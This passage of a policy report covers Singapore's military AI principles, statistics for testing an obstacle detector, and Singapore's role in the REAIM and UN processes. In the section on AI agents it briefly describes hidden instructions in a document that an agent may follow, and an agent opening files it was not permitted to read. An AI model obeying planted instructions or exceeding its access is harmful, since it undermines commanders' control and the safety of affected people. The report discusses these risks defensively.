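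Reliability is where the counting starts. In each trial the patrol boat approaches one obstacle, and the software either detects it in time or fails. The engineers want to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. They need this chance to be no more than 5% when p is 0.001:

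0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. The rule of three, an approximation that divides three by the failure rate, gives 3,000. The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass this test without a failure at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

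Even this modest claim takes 100 days of trials at 30 approaches a day. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is nearly three years at the same pace. Simulation is much faster, but the reliability of its results depends on how accurately it reproduces real water, light and boats.

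The trials must also be independent. A camera can record 3,000 pictures in a couple of minutes, but if they all show the same buoy in the same light, they amount to little more than one trial. If the pictures come from 30 separate encounters and are nearly identical within each one, the team has about 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only a failure rate above roughly 1 in 10.

The trial results apply only to sea conditions like those tested. Rougher water hides small boats behind waves, throws spray on the lens and makes the camera pitch. Suppose the detector fails once in 1,000 approaches in calm water but once in 50 in rough water, and a fifth of its approaches are in rough water. Its overall failure rate would be 4.8 in 1,000, almost five times the calm-water rate. Three thousand trials in calm water would not reveal this. If the team instead splits the 3,000 trials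 evenly among three sea states, it can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 for each.

A software update causes a similar problem. The new version is in effect a different detector, and retraining it to spot kayaks may make it worse at spotting buoys. Engineers can catch many faults with little effort by running the new version on stored pictures from the old trials. But if they also used those pictures to improve the software, a good score is weaker evidence, and they need fresh trials before they can repeat the 1 in 1,000 claim.

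This counting does not establish robustness, because an enemy does not choose obstacles at random. A separate team should try to fool the detector with painted patterns, lasers aimed at the camera or false data in an update. If one pattern hides a boat every time, the failure rate against an enemy who knows the pattern is 100%, no matter how many ordinary trials went well.

To judge safety, the engineers ask what happens after the system misses an obstacle. A boat that meets 50 obstacles a day and misses 1 in 1,000 will miss one about every 20 days. That rate may be acceptable if the boat also has radar, travels slowly and keeps away from swimmers, but it would be reckless on a fast boat with only a camera. Ng Eng Hen raised this difficulty when he announced the principles, asking whether militaries could tolerate mistakes that are statistically very rare but kill innocent people.

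### What the principles mean for AI agents

DSTA's announced work began to include AI agents nearly five years after the principles were published, and the principles suit agents less well than they suit a detector. On 20 July 2026, Joseph Leong, MINDEF's Permanent Secretary (Defence), told guests at the Digital Defence Symposium's official dinner that technology was moving "from just a tool, to an actor in its own right" (*Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, 2026). The symposium was mainly about cyber security and hostile information campaigns (MINDEF, *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience*, 2026). Leong's examples included agents that hunt for malicious software and read millions of log entries, but he did not discuss DSTA's projects.

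Leong warned that military agents may have access to sensitive data and be able to carry out "highly consequential actions, including lethal tasks". He insisted that people and institutions must remain responsible, and that commanders and senior officials could not leave the problem to IT teams. This agrees with the 2021 principle that developers and users are responsible for outcomes, but that principle leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. If Mistral supplies a model, DSTA adapts it and an officer gives it a task, each can plausibly blame another for a bad result. Leong treated designing for accountability as a problem defence organisations still have to solve.

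The term "well-defined intended use" is harder to apply. For the obstacle detector, it describes the input and the expected output. An instruction to an agent, such as "prepare a resupply plan", defines only the goal. The agent chooses which databases to search, what to calculate and perhaps whom to message. If the intended use is only the goal, almost any way of achieving it counts as intended.

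A more useful definition would also specify which files and tools the agent may use, which actions need an officer's approval, and when it must stop. Under that definition, an agent that opened files it had no permission to read would have gone outside its intended use, even if it produced a perfect plan. Testers would need a record of every step, because the finished plan would not show the violation.

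Mistakes also accumulate over tasks with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and it cannot correct them. The team could still count trials as it did for the detector, with each complete task as one trial. But staff tasks vary far more than buoys do, so it is hard to say what range of future work 3,000 test tasks represent.

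Robustness also means resisting a new kind of attack, in which an enemy hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. The agent may follow them. Safety then depends on what the agent is allowed to do next, because an officer can correct a bad draft much more easily than take back an order that has reached a unit.

Tests before use cannot cover every course of action an agent might take, so someone also has to monitor it during use and be able to interrupt it. DSTA's agreement with Mistral mentions monitoring during use, which the four principles do not.

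### Objections and replies

The four principles are too general for a supplier to build from. They call for testing "to a level appropriate for their intended use" but don't specify any levels. This omission is reasonable, because a single failure rate for all military AI would be too strict for a translation tool and too lax for a missile. But it means that the most important decision, how much testing is enough, is made in documents that outsiders cannot see.

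A second omission is human control. The responsible principle makes people answerable for what a system does, but it doesn't require anyone to approve an attack beforehand. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reports that Spain wanted clear human supervision and the United Kingdom "meaningful human control", while South Korea argued that compliance with the law does not necessarily depend on the degree of human involvement. Singapore set no level of human control in its 2024 or 2025 submission.

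Singapore replies that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies. In 2024 it supported a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with that law, and limits on the rest. It has been more cautious about a new treaty. In September 2025 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in a statement on next steps that did not call for negotiations, according to RSIS's *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the Killer Robots Debate*.

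The reply is partly persuasive. The law requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians, and as Liivoja points out, it is difficult to see how they could do so with an unreliable system. But the law does not specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon. Liivoja doubts that the American and NATO formula, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", makes this much clearer, and suggests that a more precise rule covering every kind of AI may be impossible. Singapore would therefore gain little by copying the formula.

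Singapore could gain more from a rule on switching systems off. The American and NATO principles include "governability", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. Singapore and the United Kingdom have no equivalent principle. Such a rule would affect DSTA's plans, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop. Its designers would have to build in other limits, such as a fixed operating area or a time after which it returns.

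Few test results are public, and secrecy is a reasonable explanation for part of that. A table showing the sea state in which a detector starts to fail would be very useful to an enemy. Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the test procedure. The UK Ministry of Defence has published findings on how its organisations apply its AI principles, including the role of the officers who must make sure suitable processes exist. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) publicly commits the department to lawful use and to controls proportionate to the risk.

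Singapore could likewise explain who approves a system, whether the testers are independent of the team that built it, and which updates require new trials, without revealing failure rates. The work on unmanned vessels may make some of this public, since Korean Register wants the results to shape international standards and other countries would need to see the test methods to adopt them.

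## Singapore's part in the REAIM process and where DSTA fits

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should use AI, open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The Netherlands and South Korea started it, and the first summit took place in The Hague in February 2023. Singapore has endorsed the outcome documents of all three summits so far and co-hosted the second. Ministers and MINDEF policy officials have represented the country in public. DSTA's part is much harder to establish, and the main public accounts name none of its staff.

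A government that endorses a REAIM document takes on no legal obligation. In the 2026 text, the endorsing states "invite" governments, companies and others to follow its recommendations, but the text sets no deadlines and has no procedure for checking whether anyone follows them. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), the school's Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu still treat endorsements as a measure of how far states will accept limits on military AI. The measure is rough, because a state that already does most of what a text recommends can endorse it and change little.

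### From The Hague to A Coruña

| Document | Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action | Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action | A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

In 2023, Singapore endorsed both the Call to Action and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a separate text that the United States initiated.

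Singapore took a larger part in 2024. On 26 and 27 February, MINDEF co-hosted the first REAIM consultations for Asia with the Netherlands and South Korea, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). RSIS and the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue helped organise them, and defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries attended. Chile, Türkiye and Kenya co-hosted similar meetings for their regions. Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, said these consultations had helped turn the Call to Action into the more detailed recommendations of the Blueprint.

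Singapore then co-hosted the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September with South Korea, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Participants came from 96 countries, according to MINDEF's *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (2024). Ng Eng Hen announced that Singapore endorsed the Blueprint because it was "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint", according to MINDEF's *Dr Ng* (2024). He also acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that every country will want to use AI as fully as possible to gain an edge over its adversaries.

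Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 states had signed the Pathways to Action when the summit closed. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40 signatories out of the 85 states that had attended. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. It includes all five hosts of the Seoul summit, but Singapore and the Philippines are the only South-East Asian countries on it.

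Harjani and Liu point to worsening relations between the United States and China, and to new friction between the United States and Europe. The summit also lost momentum because it took place later than planned. They reject the idea that a newer United Nations process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor that process too. This shows that the two sponsors did not want the processes to compete, but a government with few diplomats may still have preferred the UN, where it already had a seat.

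### What the Pathways to Action contains

Much of the 2026 text concerns work that a procurement agency does. REAIM recommends that states write testing requirements into their procurement rules and approve each system only for uses in which it has passed tests. It also recommends that states keep records throughout a system's life, report incidents, protect training data from tampering, and involve the people who will operate a system in developing and testing it. The text doesn't assign any of this to particular agencies, but in Singapore most of it would fall to DSTA.

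The recommendations cover several matters that Singapore's four principles leave out, including legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, training for commanders and the retirement of old systems. Another recommendation is that states consider naming a senior official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate the work across government. In Singapore, this official would more naturally be someone at MINDEF than at DSTA.

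The text is nearly as flexible on human control as Singapore's position. Decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, but the amount of human involvement may vary with the task, the technology, the risks, and how tired the operators are. Singapore could therefore endorse the document without accepting a fixed minimum of human control over weapons.

The text also encourages states to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, where national security allows. Other voluntary measures include joint exercises, visits to research centres, and arrangements for contacting one another in a crisis.

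The endorsing states left out most of the main recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that reported in September 2025. According to RSIS, the Pathways reflects two of the commission's five core recommendations: to base military AI on ethics and international law, and to have national policies that keep humans responsible. It omits the other three:

- a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons
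- a permanent forum for dialogue
- a central network of experts to help states build skills.

Harjani and Liu were not surprised by the omissions. Nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals, and new international bodies cost money. For a small country without nuclear weapons, the lack of a standing forum and a pool of experts probably matters more in practice, because they would give it regular access to technical knowledge that larger powers can develop alone.

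### The ASEAN and UN tracks

Most of Singapore's neighbours have not endorsed the Pathways, but they have agreed to a regional statement on AI in defence that is less detailed than the REAIM documents. The defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted the joint statement in Penang, Malaysia, in February 2025. According to the Government of Singapore, they committed to promoting accountable and responsible use of AI and to sharing information and lessons. Zaqy Mohamad (2025) said in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad* that it was the ministers' first statement on military AI.

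The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Singapore told the UN in 2025 that it would be "favourably disposed" to an open-ended working group on military AI, a negotiating body that every member state can join. It wanted technologists and military planners to take part alongside lawyers and policy staff. Singapore had chaired the UN's open-ended working group on cyber security from 2021 to 2025. That group ended with a consensus report and a permanent successor.

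Singapore treats autonomous weapons as a separate matter. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs considers the existing UN group of governmental experts the best place to discuss them, and hopes that states will agree on the elements of an instrument to govern them.

The UN has so far chosen to discuss military AI in "informal exchanges", a weaker format than a working group. A second resolution, in December 2025, set up three days of these exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but said that this one risked leading to global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

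Cheyenne Ong, a MINDEF analyst writing in a personal capacity, described the negotiations in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Some delegations wanted assurances that the meeting would not affect their future positions, and one wanted it to have no official status. The meeting only had to produce a factual summary.

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. Russia opposed any binding measure. Klare doesn't mention Singapore, and no statement it made there appears to be public. This is weak evidence that Singapore didn't speak, since the UN doesn't normally broadcast informal meetings. Singapore had already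 given its general position in October 2025, when its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that states needed to work towards a global consensus on responsible military AI (Lim, 2025, *Statement by Brandon Lim First Secretary at the General Debate*).

On 30 October 2026 the same UN committee adopted a third resolution, with 171 votes in favour, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). This dialogue is closer to the permanent forum that the Pathways omitted. In July, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) had argued in *AI in the Military Domain* that the Geneva meeting could lead to a single lasting forum, although the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult.

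The UN's disarmament research institute also planned to launch a forum on military AI that October, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute's head said the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped fund the centre behind the forum. More great powers backed the centre than backed the Pathways, though it is easier for a state to fund research than to accept recommendations.

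### The evidence on DSTA's role

The people from Singapore named in accounts of the process come from MINDEF or RSIS:

| Occasion | Person | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Asia consultations, February 2024 | Frederick Choo | Incoming Deputy Secretary (Policy), MINDEF |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Ng Eng Hen | Minister for Defence |
| Global Commission | Pak Shun Ng | Head of policy and strategy, MINDEF |
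| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Pak Shun Ng | Not stated in the programme |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Mei Ching Liu | Researcher, RSIS |

Pak Shun Ng, a brigadier-general, is Singapore's clearest link to the technical side of REAIM. His duties at MINDEF include policy on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner*. In earlier senior air force posts, he started experiments with AI, including one to judge which trainees would make good pilots. The A Coruña programme, REAIM (2026), lists a speaker of the same name, almost certainly him, in a session on how companies should behave. Liu moderated a session on building confidence between states.

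The programme identifies nobody as coming from DSTA, but it gives few affiliations and lists only speakers. It also mentions an exhibition of AI uses without naming the exhibitors. DSTA engineers may have attended, or advised MINDEF before the summits, since advising the ministry on technology is one of the agency's legal functions. The "defence officials" at the 2024 consultations could also have included some of them. This is inference, but the record does indicate that MINDEF led Singapore's participation and that DSTA had no visible part in it.

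DSTA organises the Singapore Defence Technology Summit, a forum separate from REAIM that brings together officials, companies and researchers. MINDEF's defence technology leaders proposed the summit, and Ng Eng Hen approved it as a pilot that he was ready to drop. The first summit attracted about 50 senior figures from 20 countries, and the fifth, in March 2025, attracted about 100 from 40. Total attendance is higher, with about 400 delegates at the second summit in 2019, according to *Smart Tech Agile Defence Discussed at Tech Summit* (Tham, 2019).

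Ministers have used this summit to announce or explain the government's AI policies, with DSTA providing the venue and audience. Ng Eng Hen introduced the four principles there in 2021 and also spoke of multilateral arrangements against irresponsible military AI, including the US-led AI Partnership for Defense (Milipol Asia-Pacific's *Military use of artificial intelligence has potential for destruction and disruption*). In 2025 Heng Swee Keat called for safeguards to keep decisions "ethical, transparent and accountable", GovInsider reported. He also described a S$20 million research grant from MINDEF and AI Singapore for work on self-driving vehicles and materials (Heng, 2025, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit 2025*).

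At the 2025 summit, Ng Eng Hen complained that the people who create a technology often join the discussion of its safeguards late or not at all. He thought that technical experts with "the same speaking rights as others" might produce more practical results, though he wasn't sure there was still time. Cheyenne Ong similarly wanted defence officials included in UN discussions, because diplomats and lawyers cannot credibly promise how armed forces will use AI and because cooperation on testing needs technical knowledge. She also suggested that like-minded countries might achieve more at defence conferences. Both arguments support a larger public role for DSTA, which works on test methods and already runs such a conference.

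### Whether the process is worth the effort

Harjani and Liu still think middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea can keep REAIM going without the United States and China. But the A Coruña summit ended without an announcement of a fourth. They argue that after three documents, the participants should concentrate on putting safeguards into practice, or states will keep pursuing military advantage without restraint.

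Singapore's ministers base their arguments on the country's small size. The government told the UN that multilateral institutions and laws are especially critical to the survival of small states. Zaqy Mohamad, then senior minister of state for defence, argued in Seoul in September 2025 that innovation had outpaced governance and that no country could fix this alone. Ng Eng Hen was less hopeful, saying in February 2025 that "the jury is still out" on whether the world could agree even on civilian AI.

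His successor, Chan Chun Sing, has put more weight on smaller groups. He favours "coalitions of the able and willing" that test ideas before others join, and cited Singapore's work with the Netherlands and South Korea on military AI as an example, according to BritCham Singapore's *Chan Chun Sing calls for more partnerships with like-minded countries*. After A Coruña, that is a more realistic case for REAIM than hoping for global consensus. A group of 45 states can agree on how to test and document AI, but their agreement cannot protect Singapore from a power that ignores it.

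The Pathways' practical effect on DSTA depends partly on where its suppliers are based. States that endorsed the Pathways agreed to raise awareness of its approach among their own companies. France and South Korea endorsed it, so Mistral, Thales and Korean Register should hear the same recommendations from their governments as DSTA does from MINDEF. Shield AI and Anduril are American, and the United States did not endorse it. If DSTA wants them to keep audit trails or report incidents as the Pathways recommends, it will probably have to require this in its contracts.
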